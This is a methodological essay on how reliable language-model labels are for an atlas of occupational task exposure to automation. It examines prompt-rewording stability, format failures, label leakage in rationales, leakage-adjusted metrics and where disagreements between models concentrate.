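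The freelancers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The paper reports an overall kappa of 0.24 for the models across wordings, but its breakdown by task and model averages 0.40. Both are far below the 0.89 for an unchanged prompt. The freelancers' kappa was higher even though it also includes disagreements between different people. An older German study that Subasic and colleagues cite found a similarly modest effect on people, whose agreement fell from 0.81 to 0.72 when the researchers paraphrased the guidelines.

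The comparison somewhat favors people, because each freelancer saw several versions of the instructions and could settle on one interpretation, while a model processes each prompt separately. The choice of statistic also matters, since Krippendorff's alpha for the freelancers was only 0.63. But these points don't fully explain the gap between people and models, at least for grading prompts like these.

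Rewording the prompt sometimes changed individual labels without changing the conclusions drawn from them. Subasic and colleagues also used the graders to rank four models, and checked whether the order changed with the wording. Individual scores for general reply quality were among the least stable, yet the ranking for one set of dialogues never changed. Scores for the correctness of factual answers were steadier, but models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons. The four models were presumably close together on correctness, so small shifts in scores could reorder them. Small shifts could also reorder occupations with similar exposure scores.

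### A changed label or a broken output

Most labelling prompts require a strict format, usually JSON, a way of writing named fields that a program can read. Rewording a prompt can break the format without changing the model's judgement, and a test that doesn't separate format errors from changed judgements will count both as instability.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four topics, using an original prompt and three rewordings, and ran each prompt three times. The models had to return the topic, a short supporting quotation and a list of three telling phrases, all in JSON. To separate formatting errors from changes in the label, the researchers recovered the topic from malformed JSON wherever they could identify it in the text.

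| Model | Wording | Readable JSON | Same topic as under the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 98.6% | |
| | First rewording | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| | Second rewording | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| | Third rewording | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 94.7% | |
| | First rewording | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| | Second rewording | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| | Third rewording | 96.0% | 93.9% |

Two of the rewordings made much of Qwen's output unreadable but barely changed the topics it chose. With the unchanged prompt, Qwen gave the same topic in all three runs for 97.7% of items, so rewording changed the topic for perhaps 3% or 4% of items beyond random variation. Five of the eight models produced readable output under nearly every wording.

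Maiti and Chowdhury describe the rewordings as preserving the instructions, but the appendix shows a small difference. The original requires the phrases to be "a list of exactly three items", and the second rewording also uses the word "list". The first and third require only that the field contain three distinct substrings. These are the two rewordings under which Qwen failed, and the failed output printed in the paper has three phrases without the brackets that make a list. Qwen may have been following a less complete instruction. This explanation doesn't fit Llama, which failed under the second rewording but not the third.

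The control for random variation is harder to use for some models. The share of items with a stable topic is always slightly below the share of items whose JSON was readable in all three runs, which suggests that unreadable answers were counted as changed topics. For Olmo-3-7B, the least stable model, the two figures are 34.0% and 34.7%. The apparent changes of topic could therefore be mostly unreadable answers.

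Broken output can also skew later statistics, because researchers usually drop answers they cannot read. If one kind of task breaks the format more often, it will be underrepresented. The Atlas requested its labels in a mode that makes the model return JSON, which prevents most broken output. Even so, about 3% of tasks in the run without countries had no usable label.

### The order of the options

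A model may favour a label because of its position in the prompt's list. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) used a method from opinion surveys, where researchers shuffle the answers to detect people who habitually choose the first one. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers, based on their abstracts, as a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then changed which letter stood for which option, changed the order of the options while keeping their letters, or asked what the contribution was *not*.

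All runs used a temperature of zero. The smallest model changed its label for 10.5% to 25.4% of papers, depending on how the prompt was changed. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, still averaged more than 5%. The rarest category, hypotheses, generally had the most label changes. Swapping letters does not change the question, so the label changes that follow are harder to justify than those that follow a rewording. The reversed question is a weaker test because it offered pairs such as "new finding or new theory" and is harder to answer.

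Exposure levels have a natural order, so shuffling them would make little sense, but a researcher could list level 3 first. The order in which the model gives its answers may matter more. The Atlas prompt makes the model write the technology channel before the exposure level, and its rules allow only level 0 or 1 when the channel is "none". A model that writes "none" has thus already classified the task as unexposed, although the prompt instructs it to judge exposure separately from the channel. A researcher could easily test the effect by asking for the level first and counting how many tasks cross the threshold between unexposed and exposed.

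### Wording and model together

A wording that works well with one model can fail with another. Kappa across the five wordings in the study by Subasic and colleagues varied with the question and the model at once:

| What the model graded | GPT-4o | Kimi-K2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
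| Correctness of an answer | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Support for an answer in the source | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| General quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

GPT-oss-120B was the most stable model across prompt wordings when labelling whether a reply is correct, and the least stable when labelling whether it is interesting. A single stability score for each model would hide this difference.

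Larger changes to the prompt show the same pattern. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, compared a standard prompt with two popular additions on four political science tasks. One addition told the model that it was an expert political scientist, and the other told it to reason step by step. They scored six open models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the right labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are right.

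On a task about how distant climate change sounds in parliamentary speeches, prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1's score from 0.57 to 0.64, while assigning the model an expert role lowered it to 0.23. On the tone of economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47. Averaged over all the models, both additions to the prompt had an effect close to zero. The climate scores are uncertain because two of the three questions applied to only about a tenth of the 1,037 sentences, but the news result is based on 420 articles.

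These additions go beyond rewording, and F1 measures accuracy, not stability, so a model could keep the same F1 under two prompts while making its mistakes on different items. But the results suggest that some of the disagreement between models comes from giving them all a prompt that suits one of them better. When gpt-5.4-mini relabelled the Atlas's tasks, it used the same prompt that had produced Gemini's labels. A different wording might reduce or increase the 25% disagreement on exposed status.

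Testing each model with each wording would show whether the disagreement between models depends on the wording. With two models, four wordings, 1,000 tasks and two runs of each combination, the test would take 16,000 requests, less than 1% of the number the Atlas needed. If the models disagreed by about the same amount under every wording, the disagreement would be a property of the models. If the amount depended heavily on the wording, a relabelling test with a single prompt would be a poor guide to how much the models differ.

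### When a rewording asks a different question

A paraphrase test assumes that rewording a prompt should not change the answer, which is fair only if the question stays the same. Several of the rewordings in these studies change the question. Subasic and colleagues ask in one prompt whether a reply is understandable, and in its rewording whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation of tax law could be understandable without being easy. Liu's original prompt reserves the lowest grade of truthfulness for inaccurate statements that make "a ridiculous claim", while a rewording reserves it for those that are completely false and "highly misleading", and many misleading statements are not ridiculous.

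An automatic similarity check did not predict which rewordings would change the labels. Subasic and colleagues used a language model to score how similar their prompts were in meaning, and the average was 0.93 out of 1. But pairs with higher scores did not produce more similar labels (the correlation was −0.11 and not significant). People also rated whether two prompts called for the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves some doubt about whether the prompts were equivalent.

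Rewording the prompt could change the Atlas's labels because its threshold for exposure depends on a few ordinary words. A task is exposed if technology could take over a "nontrivial share" of its core and typical employers *would* then reduce human labour. Most readers would accept replacing "nontrivial" with "substantial", or "would" with "could", as a paraphrase, but either change might move thousands of tasks across the threshold. GPT-5.4 had to preserve the numeric thresholds, but that requirement did not cover these words.

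A rewording test can keep the definitions word for word and change only the text around them, so that any change in the labels is clearly unwanted. This makes the test easier to pass, because the definitions are the part another researcher would be most likely to write differently.

It is better to test rewordings that keep the same definitions first, then test new definitions, and report the results separately. Averaging over several prompts reduces noise from random variation and accidents of phrasing, but a difference between two reasonable definitions of exposure is not noise. If 40% of tasks count as exposed when employers *would* cut labour and 55% when they *could*, the average of 47.5% describes neither. Readers need both percentages and the definition used for each.

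## What recovering a label from its rationale shows

A rationale lets a reader check a label without redoing the judgement, but only if it fits the label. Rationale recovery tests this by having an independent model predict the hidden label from the task and the rationale.

For the Atlas, the independent model correctly predicted 99% of the time whether a task counted as exposed, far above the agreement in the other two stability tests. But the Atlas prompt makes a high figure likely whether the reasons are good or bad, and the test lacked the controls needed to show how much the reasons contributed.

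### The Atlas test

Garg and colleagues sampled 1,000 task-country records, 250 from each exposure level. For each record, gpt-5.4-mini predicted the exposure level, the technology channel and the labour margin. The same model had also relabelled the Atlas's tasks without rationales, which gives a rough comparison.

| | Recovery, with the rationale | Relabelling, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed or not | 99.0% | 75.1% |
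| Exact level | 71.5% | 48.1% |
| Within one level | 100% | 95.0% |
| Technology channel | 67.7% | 61.8% |
| Labour margin, exposed tasks | 74.8% | 48.5% |

Only 10 of the 1,000 predictions fell on the wrong side of the threshold for "exposed". Half the sample was exposed, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.98. For the exact level, kappa is about 0.62, because the predictor often chose the wrong level on the correct side of the threshold. A predictor that always chose the correct side and then picked at random between its two levels would get the exact level right half the time.

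The rationales seem to have helped a great deal with exposed status and the labour margin, but very little with the technology channel. This fits the prompt, which required the rationale to explain the exposure level and the route but only to be consistent with the channel. The comparison is rough because the relabelling test did not specify a country and had a different mix of levels.

The recovery test used country-specific labels, but it doesn't test the country adjustments, because the predictor can recover a label without checking whether a claim about a country is true.

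### A keyword search for contradictions

Garg and colleagues also searched 2,320,863 rationales for phrases that conflict with the label. They wrote five rules, plus a filter that ignores matches in negated phrases such as "not widely deployed".

| Conflict | Records checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, but the rationale denies that automation is possible | 175,802 | 19 |
| Level 0, but the rationale describes standard automation as available | 794,423 | 549 |
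| Technology would assist workers, but the rationale describes replacement | 95,375 | 1 |
| Technology would replace workers, but the rationale describes only assistance | 357,000 | 0 |
| AI is not material, but the rationale invokes AI | 1,673,970 | 2,099 |
| Any of these | 2,320,863 | 2,654 |

The check flagged 0.11% of records, and nearly four in five of those concern AI rather than exposure. Garg and colleagues don't treat the 0.11% as an error rate, because keywords can miss a subtle contradiction or flag a harmless phrase.

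The rules also leave most records unchecked for exposure, because the two that concern it cover only levels 0 and 3, which make up 42% of the records. If the model labelled a task level 1 and then wrote that ordinary software already does most of the work, no rule would catch it, even though the label and the reason would be on opposite sides of the threshold.

The recovery test suggests that the search misses some conflicts. If the test's failure rate of 10 in 1,000 held across the Atlas, about 23,000 records would fail, while the two exposure rules flagged 568. Some of those failures will come from gpt-5.4-mini misreading a good rationale, so the true number of conflicts is probably lower.

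A researcher could measure how many contradictions the search misses by planting some. For many tasks, the Atlas has a level 0 rationale for one country and a level 3 rationale for another. Swapping them creates records whose labels contradict their rationales, and the share of these records that the rules flag is the rules' sensitivity. If the rules caught one planted contradiction in twenty, a flag rate of 0.11% would imply a true rate of about 2%, assuming that every flag was genuine.

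### Why high recovery is partly built in

The Atlas prompt fixes the order in which the model writes its answer. The channel, exposure level, margin and AI fields come first and the rationale comes later, with an instruction to keep it consistent with those choices. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so by the time it starts the rationale, the label is already part of its input. The model is then justifying a decision that it has already written down. (It ran on a "low thinking" setting, which allows some hidden reasoning before the answer, but the rationale is a separate sentence that the model writes afterwards.)

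The prompt also asks for different kinds of sentence above and below the exposed threshold. At levels 0 and 1, the model must explain why the task remains assistive or non-automated. At levels 2 and 3, it must give the economic reason for the exposure and the route. A predictor could therefore recover exposed status from the type of sentence, without following the argument.

Many rationales also contain the verdict explicitly. For wound care in Greece, the model wrote that the work "cannot be reliably automated or meaningfully substituted by current technology". For calculating bills and commissions in Saudi Arabia, it wrote that standard business software routinely automates the work. Anyone could guess from either sentence whether the task was labeled exposed, without knowing what the task was, which researchers call label leakage.

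The country's name can also leak information about the label. Garg and colleagues list the task and the rationale as the predictor's inputs, but many rationales name the country, particularly for poorer countries. Only 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan count as exposed, so someone who knew only that a record came from South Sudan could answer "not exposed" and nearly always be right.

### The controls a recovery test needs

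Researchers in natural language processing worked on this problem years before the Atlas. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, measured the value of a rationale as a difference:

gain = accuracy with the input and the rationale − accuracy with the input alone

The researchers used two kinds of question for which people had written rationales. In natural language inference, the rater reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In commonsense question answering, the rater picks the best of three or five answers. They trained small models to predict the correct answer from the input, the rationale, or both. The table's accuracies for the input alone are derived from their other published figures.

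| | Input alone | Rationale alone | Both | Gain over input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 91.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 7.8 points |
| Commonsense, three answers | 69.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 21.3 points |
| Commonsense, five answers | 61.8% | 68.6% | 80.8% | 19.1 points |

The sentence pairs have the highest recovery and the smallest gain, because a model could already answer most of them without help. Their rationales also worked almost as well alone as with the sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second calls them a young mother and her daughter. The rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The words "does not imply" strongly hint at the answer, even without the two sentences.

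A recovery test for task labels needs the same predictor to label the same records four times:

1. From the task and the country alone, to show how much it can guess without a reason.
2. From the rationale alone, to show how often the rationale gives the label away.
3. From the task, the country and the rationale, which is the usual recovery figure.
4. From the task, the country and a rationale with the verdict words removed, to show whether the reason itself points to the label.

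Suppose a researcher does this for 1,000 records, half of them exposed, and gets these invented results:

| What the predictor sees | Correct on exposed status |
|---|---|
| Task and country | 78% |
| Rationale alone | 95% |
| Task, country and rationale | 99% |
| Task, country and rationale without verdict words | 84% |

The predictor recovers the label 99% of the time, as in the Atlas, but the gain over predicting from the task and country alone is 21 points. Removing the verdict words reduces that gain to 6 points, so about 15 of the 21 points came from words that state the conclusion. If the predictor had been right 97% of the time from the task and country alone, 99% recovery would have been a gain of only 2 points.

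Garg and colleagues report only the third of these results. The relabelling test comes closest to the first, but in that test the model was not given the country and had to match a different set of labels.

### Adjusting for leakage

A researcher can also adjust for leakage without editing any rationales. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, started from the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict what a model will answer. They used a small language model as the observer and sorted explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The score, known as LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

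LAS = ½ × (average gain among leaking explanations + average gain among the rest)

Giving the groups equal weight stops the leaking rationales from dominating the result just because there are more of them. In the invented example, 950 rationales leak and 50 do not. Suppose that in the leaking group the predictor gets 740 records right from the task and country alone and 948 when the rationale is added, a gain of 21.9 points. In the other group, it goes from 40 right to 42, a gain of 4 points. LAS is then about 13 points, compared with an unadjusted gain of 21. A weakness of the measure is that half of this score depends on only 50 records.

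Hase and colleagues applied LAS to people's explanations and to four ways of training a model to explain its answers. In two of these, the model wrote the explanation without being given the answer, and in the other two it wrote the explanation to support a given answer.

| Who explained, and how | Sentence pairs: recovery | LAS | Commonsense: recovery | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
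| One model answers and explains; answer not given | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One model answers and explains; answer given | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Separate models answer and explain; answer not given | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Separate models answer and explain; answer given | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

Giving the model an answer to explain raised recovery by 6 to 11 points in all four comparisons. The Atlas's model also has an answer to explain, since it writes the label before the rationale. The models in those comparisons were much smaller and older, so the size of the effect may be different for the Atlas, but the direction is probably the same.

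The table also shows that a recovery figure near 100% can mean little. On the sentence pairs, one model's explanations allowed almost perfect recovery but had a LAS of only 4.3, with a 95% interval that reached almost to zero. On the commonsense questions, the explanations with the highest recovery, higher even than that of the human explanations, had a slightly negative LAS.

An explanation can leak the answer and still be good, since people naturally mention their conclusion when they explain it. By the observer model's estimate, about 85% of people's explanations for the commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97% of those for the sentence pairs. LAS is only meant to keep a stated conclusion from counting as a reason.

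Human ratings of explanations have the same problem. When Hase and colleagues collected ratings from crowd workers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Mouchel and colleagues sensibly hid the rationales from their annotators, because a confidently worded rationale might have made either label look better.

### Removing the verdict from the reason

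LAS gives a restated label less weight but does not measure what the rest of the sentence adds. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to do that by comparing each rationale with an empty one that only joins the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the empty rationale is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. The score is

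REV = log p(label, given the rationale and the empty rationale) − log p(label, given the empty rationale)

Two separately trained models supply the probabilities. If the probability of the label rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score is about 0.17. A score of zero means that the rationale adds nothing beyond a restatement, and a negative score means that it makes the label less probable.

The empty rationale contains the answer, so a model that detects this can predict the label with near certainty, which leaves nothing for the real rationale to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *RORA* and add that LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks the label, because one of its two groups is then empty. This is a practical concern for the Atlas, because a predictor given only the rationale might recover exposed status almost every time.

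Their own measure teaches the predictor to ignore the words that give the label away:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone, and the researchers find the words it relies on. It is too simple to follow much reasoning, so these are mostly words that reveal the answer.
2. Another model fills in those words again for each possible label, producing versions that hint at different answers.
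3. A larger model learns to predict the true label from all the versions, with a penalty if it relies on different cues in different versions. The revealing words now change while the true label stays the same, so they stop being useful.
4. The score is the average of log p(label, given the input and the rationale) − log p(label, given the input alone).

Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They used lists of relevant facts written by people, along with rationales they deliberately made to leak. The table compares their measure with a version without the protection against leakage, and with REV.

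| Rationale | RORA | Without protection | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 |
| Relevant facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 |
| Statement of the answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 |

Without protection, a bare statement of the answer scored 0.673, more than five times as high as the relevant facts. That is close to the maximum of 0.69 for a question the predictor would otherwise get right only half the time. REV also ranked the bare answer above the facts. With protection, the facts scored about three times as high as the bare answer, and adding the answer to them made almost no difference.

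The protection mattered much less for rationales that models wrote in the ordinary way. People rated GPT-4's rationales highest, followed by those from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and both RORA and the unprotected version ranked the models in the same order. How much leakage distorts a recovery test therefore depends on how often the rationales state their verdict, which the Atlas prompt encourages models to do.

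The full method requires training several models, although the Atlas has more than enough records for that. A simpler approach is to delete the verdict words, but Jiang and colleagues warn that plain masking does not work for free text. One difficulty is that the same words often express both the verdict and the reason. If a rationale cites a lack of digital records, deleting "lack" removes the reason along with the hint. It would probably be better to have a third model rewrite each rationale as a neutral list of facts about the task and country, and run the predictor on the list alone to see how much label information still leaks.

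### Whether the stated reason produced the label

Even a rationale with no leakage may not give the reason the model chose the label. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it sounds right. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat an association between label and rationale as necessary for faithfulness. A rationale unrelated to the label could not describe the decision. But the association is not sufficient, because a model can learn to answer well and to write convincing explanations as two separate skills.

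They proposed two tests that look further into the model. One adds noise to the model's processing of the input and checks whether the label and the rationale get worse together. The other checks whether the same input words influence both. A small model they had trained to answer and explain did well on both tests. Even so, they present passing the tests as a minimum requirement for faithfulness, not as proof of it.

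Models can also write reasonable explanations for labels that they did not choose. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had models explain every possible label for each pair of sentences, then used the explanations to help models estimate how a large group of people would split between the labels. When they supplied a few human labels and selected explanations to match, GPT-4o's estimates were almost as accurate as with human-written explanations. A fitting rationale is therefore weak evidence for a label. In *REV*, a rationale for a wrong answer can likewise get a positive score if it supports that answer with new information.

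As a further control for the Atlas, a researcher could have Gemini write a rationale for the opposite label on each of the 1,000 records and then rerun the recovery test. If gpt-5.4-mini recovered the opposite label 99% of the time too, the original figure would mostly reflect Gemini's ability to justify whatever label it is given.

People's labels and reasons do not match one to one either. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that annotators who chose the same label sometimes had different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) found that some annotators gave similar explanations for different labels. If two people give the same reason for different labels, no reader can recover both labels from the reason alone. Moderate recovery can therefore reflect honest borderline judgements, and recovery near 100%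 may mean that the rationales contain the label as well as the reason.

Models' explanations may also be easier to classify because they are similar in style. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for judging sentence pairs, and treated each response as a separate participant. They varied the generation settings, used different sizes of model from the same family, and pooled responses from different models. Groups of models could produce a spread of labels similar to people's, though some of their judgements and patterns of disagreement were peculiar to them. Their explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. If a model tends to use one stock phrase for tasks that resist automation and another for tasks that do not, a predictor can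 recover the label from those phrases alone.

### Whether the content of a reason tracks the score

In the study of British jobs by Henseke and colleagues, the nine models wrote a one-sentence justification after each set of probabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was not one of the nine, coded 18,583 of these sentences with fourteen tags. Some tags mark affordance cues, which are mentions of something AI can do for the task. Others mark human constraints, explicit limitations, or features of style such as hedging. Henseke and colleagues then tested whether the tags predicted the exposure score.

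Each additional affordance cue was associated with a score about 0.084 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, while human constraints and explicit limitations were associated with lower scores. Part of this reflects the task, because writing a report gives a model more to say about AI's abilities than carrying bricks does. When ratings of the same activity in the same occupation were compared, the association with affordance cues fell by about half, to 0.040. So when models disagreed about the same piece of work, the ones that gave higher scores tended to mention more of what AI could do.

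This is better evidence than a raw recovery rate because it compares ratings of the same work, which serves the same purpose as the task-only control, and it accounts for the length and style of the sentences. A second coding model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recoded 10,989 justifications and agreed with DeepSeek on 87.4% of tags on average, so the result does not depend on one model's coding.

The tags may still pick up some leakage, since a sentence that calls AI's help "limited" nearly states a low score. The link also varied widely in strength between models. An additional affordance cue went with a score 0.191 higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 0.020 higher for GPT-5.4. The prompt asked for an analysis of each task before the output, but the models wrote the coded justifications after the probabilities, so the justifications may describe the scores without having influenced them.

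### Using rationales as evidence

Faithfulness matters more when researchers use the rationales as data. Garg and colleagues searched them for conditions that might explain why the same task counts as exposed in one country and not in another. They removed country names and labels from the rationales, chose 20 candidate concepts for each comparison, and then tested those concepts on 2,000 new pairs of rationales. Rationales for exposed labels more often mentioned machinery, structured records and digital systems, while those for unexposed labels more often mentioned local knowledge and trust.

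They rightly present these patterns as hypotheses. The prompt instructed the model to mention a country-specific reason whenever possible, so the model may have mentioned poor digital records because it was asked for such a reason. The analysis shows how the model justifies different labels for different countries, which could differ from what made it assign them.

Of 18,797 pairs of rationales, each for the same task in a richer and a poorer country, only 0.4% were nearly identical. About three-quarters used different words but had a similar meaning, and the rest differed in meaning too. So the model was not simply changing the country name in a fixed sentence. However, some of the variation in wording may be random, since Garg and colleagues report no second run for the same country.

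Changing the stated reason would be a more direct test. Suppose the model labels a task unexposed in a country and gives the lack of digital records as the reason. A researcher could run the prompt again with an added sentence stating that firms there keep complete digital records. If the label stayed the same in most such cases, the missing records probably did not decide it. As in a paraphrase test, the researcher would also need to repeat the unchanged prompt and try a version with an irrelevant added sentence. If the label changed, that would show that the model responds to the condition when it is mentioned in the prompt, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the condition mattered originally.

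### What a coherent record is good for

High recovery is still useful for checking the data. If a processing error had paired labels with the wrong rationales, for example, a predictor could not have recovered the labels 99% of the time. High recovery also shows that another model can tell from the rationale which side of the threshold the label is on.

A person might find it harder than a model does to recover a label from its rationale. When Hase and colleagues took the observer's role themselves, they were worse than models at predicting models' answers but better at predicting people's. Having a few people try to recover a sample of the Atlas's labels would show whether the rationales are as clear to people as to models.

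Readable rationales help most when someone checks their claims. *EVADE* (2025) takes a related approach to sentence pairs, generating explanations for labels and validating them to detect errors. In the Atlas, the rationale for calculating bills in Burundi depends on the claim that standard business software there can already do the sums. Someone who knows Burundian firms could judge whether that is enough to reduce the labour those firms use. The recovery test does not check the claim, so gpt-5.4-mini would recover the label just as easily if the claim were false.

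## Where disagreements concentrate

Which tasks two raters disagree about can matter more than how many, because a disagreement can change a country's share of exposed tasks only if the raters put the task on opposite sides of the threshold for counting as exposed. An overall agreement figure does not show which tasks these are.

A confusion matrix shows where the disagreements are. Each row covers the tasks that one rater gave a particular label, and the columns show how the other rater labelled them. Researchers can also calculate agreement for each field of the record and each type of task.

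### Relabelling: a pull towards level 2

Garg and colleagues printed this matrix for their relabelling test in the May 2026 version of their paper. The rows are Gemini's labels, and the last column sums the cells on the other side of the exposed threshold. Some rows do not total 100% because of rounding.

| Gemini's label | GPT: 0 | GPT: 1 | GPT: 2 | GPT: 3 | Crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
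| 0 | 8% | 66% | 25% | 1% | 26% |
| 1 | 2% | 42% | 55% | 2% | 57% |
| 2 | 1% | 17% | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 83% | 14% | 3% |

The labels tend towards level 2, which Garg and colleagues describe less exactly as compression towards the middle of the scale. When Gemini labelled a task 1, gpt-5.4-mini was more likely to label it 2 than 1.

A matrix like this would look somewhat compressed even if both models used the scale in the same way, because labels of 0 or 3 that arose by chance tend not to repeat. The better check is how often each model used each label. The published figures allow an estimate, because the rates in the rows have to average out to the overall agreement of 48.1% (exact), 75.1% (exposed or not) and 95.0% (within one level). Only one mix of Gemini's labels does that, and it also gives the mix for gpt-5.4-mini:

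| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 13% | 23% | 44% | 20% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2% | 26% | 67% | 5% | 72% |

Gemini used the two ends of the scale for about a third of tasks, and gpt-5.4-mini used them for about 7%. These estimates could be off by a few points because the published rates are rounded, but gpt-5.4-mini clearly favored the middle of the scale more than Gemini did. Both models had nearly the same average level, about 1.7, so comparing averages would not show this difference.

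The estimates also make the relabelling result look weaker. Because two-thirds of one model's labels are at level 2, two raters labelling at random in these proportions would be within one level of each other about 83% of the time. Kappa is about 0.18 for the exact level and about 0.43 for exposed status. The Atlas's country-by-country proportions implied higher values, 0.26 to 0.31 for the exact level and about 0.50 for exposed status.

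The published totals also show, without any estimation, how the disagreements divide. On this scale, a difference of two or more levels always crosses the threshold, since the only such pairs are 0 and 2, 1 and 3, and 0 and 3. Subtracting one agreement figure from another therefore gives the size of each group:

| | Same level | One level apart, same side | Levels 1 and 2 | Two or more levels apart |
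|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 48.1% | 27.0% | 19.9% | 5.0% |
| Rationale recovery | 71.5% | 27.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

The two tests have almost the same share of harmless one-level differences but differ in how many labels cross the threshold. In relabelling, four in five of the crossings (about 3,600 tasks) were between levels 1 and 2.

### Rationale recovery: the same model errs the other way

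In the recovery test, gpt-5.4-mini read Gemini's rationale as well as the task. Garg and colleagues report these results for 250 records at each level:

| Atlas label | Predicted 0 | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 66% | 32% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 76% | 22% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

More than half of the errors are level 1 records that gpt-5.4-mini predicted as level 0. In relabelling, the same model had done the reverse and moved most level 0 tasks up to level 1. When it read only a title, it assigned level 0 to about 2% of tasks. When it read Gemini's reasons, it assigned level 0 to about 41% of records, although only 25% of the records were level 0. Its tendency to avoid the bottom of the scale therefore depends on what it reads.

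The Atlas prompt probably explains this cell, because it gives the same instruction for rationales at levels 0 and 1. A rationale that lists obstacles to automation fits either level, and a reader would naturally choose the lower one. The errors between levels 2 and 3 are about equally common in both directions, so they look more like uncertainty about what counts as a "large share".

Neither kind of error affects a country's share of exposed tasks, but both affect any result that uses the average level or reports level 1 on its own, such as an estimate of how much work technology could assist without replacing anyone.

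Disagreement about the technology channel was also more common below the threshold. In the October version of their paper, Garg and colleagues report that the predictor recovered the channel for 72.8% of exposed records and 67.7% of all records. Half the records were exposed, so it must have recovered the channel for about 62.6% of unexposed ones. The prompt allows more choice below the threshold, because a level 1 task may have either the channel "none" or the channel of whatever technology assists with it.

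### Rewording: mostly small moves, often across the threshold

In Garg and colleagues' rewording test, any two of the three rewordings produced exactly the same level for 82% to 84% of tasks, and all three did for 74.7%. Nearly all the differences were of one level. The paper does not break down the test's results by original level.

In May they added that the changes "rarely cross the exposed threshold". This seems inconsistent with their own figures, since each rewording changed the exposed status of 113 to 157 of the 1,000 tasks. The October version drops the remark and describes the threshold as more sensitive.

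Most of those changes must have been between levels 1 and 2. Only 20 to 40 tasks per rewording moved by two or more levels, so between 73 and 137 crossed the threshold by a single level. Only the 500 tasks that started at level 1 or 2 could do that. Rewording the prompt therefore moved between 15% and 27% of those 500 tasks across the threshold, although some of them would also have moved if the original prompt had been repeated.

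### Why the headline figures do not form a ranking

Agreement on exposed status was 99% in rationale recovery, 84% to 89% under rewording and 75% in relabelling. Each test used a different set of items and gave the rater different information, so these figures are not enough to conclude that the reasons are the most stable part of the Atlas and the choice of model the least.

| | Items | Mix of levels | Country named | Who labelled them again |
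|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 18,169 tasks | As in the full list | No | gpt-5.4-mini, from the task title |
| Rewording | 1,000 tasks | 250 per level | No | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, from the task title |
| Rationale recovery | 1,000 task-country records | 250 per level | Yes | gpt-5.4-mini, from the task and Gemini's rationale |

The mix of levels matters because agreement varies so much from one level to another. A sample with equal numbers at each level is a sensible design, since a simple random sample of 1,000 country-by-country records would contain only about 75 at level 3. But the result then describes the sample and not the full list. To correct it, a researcher weights the agreement at each level by that level's share of the full list:

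agreement in the full list = w₀a₀ + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

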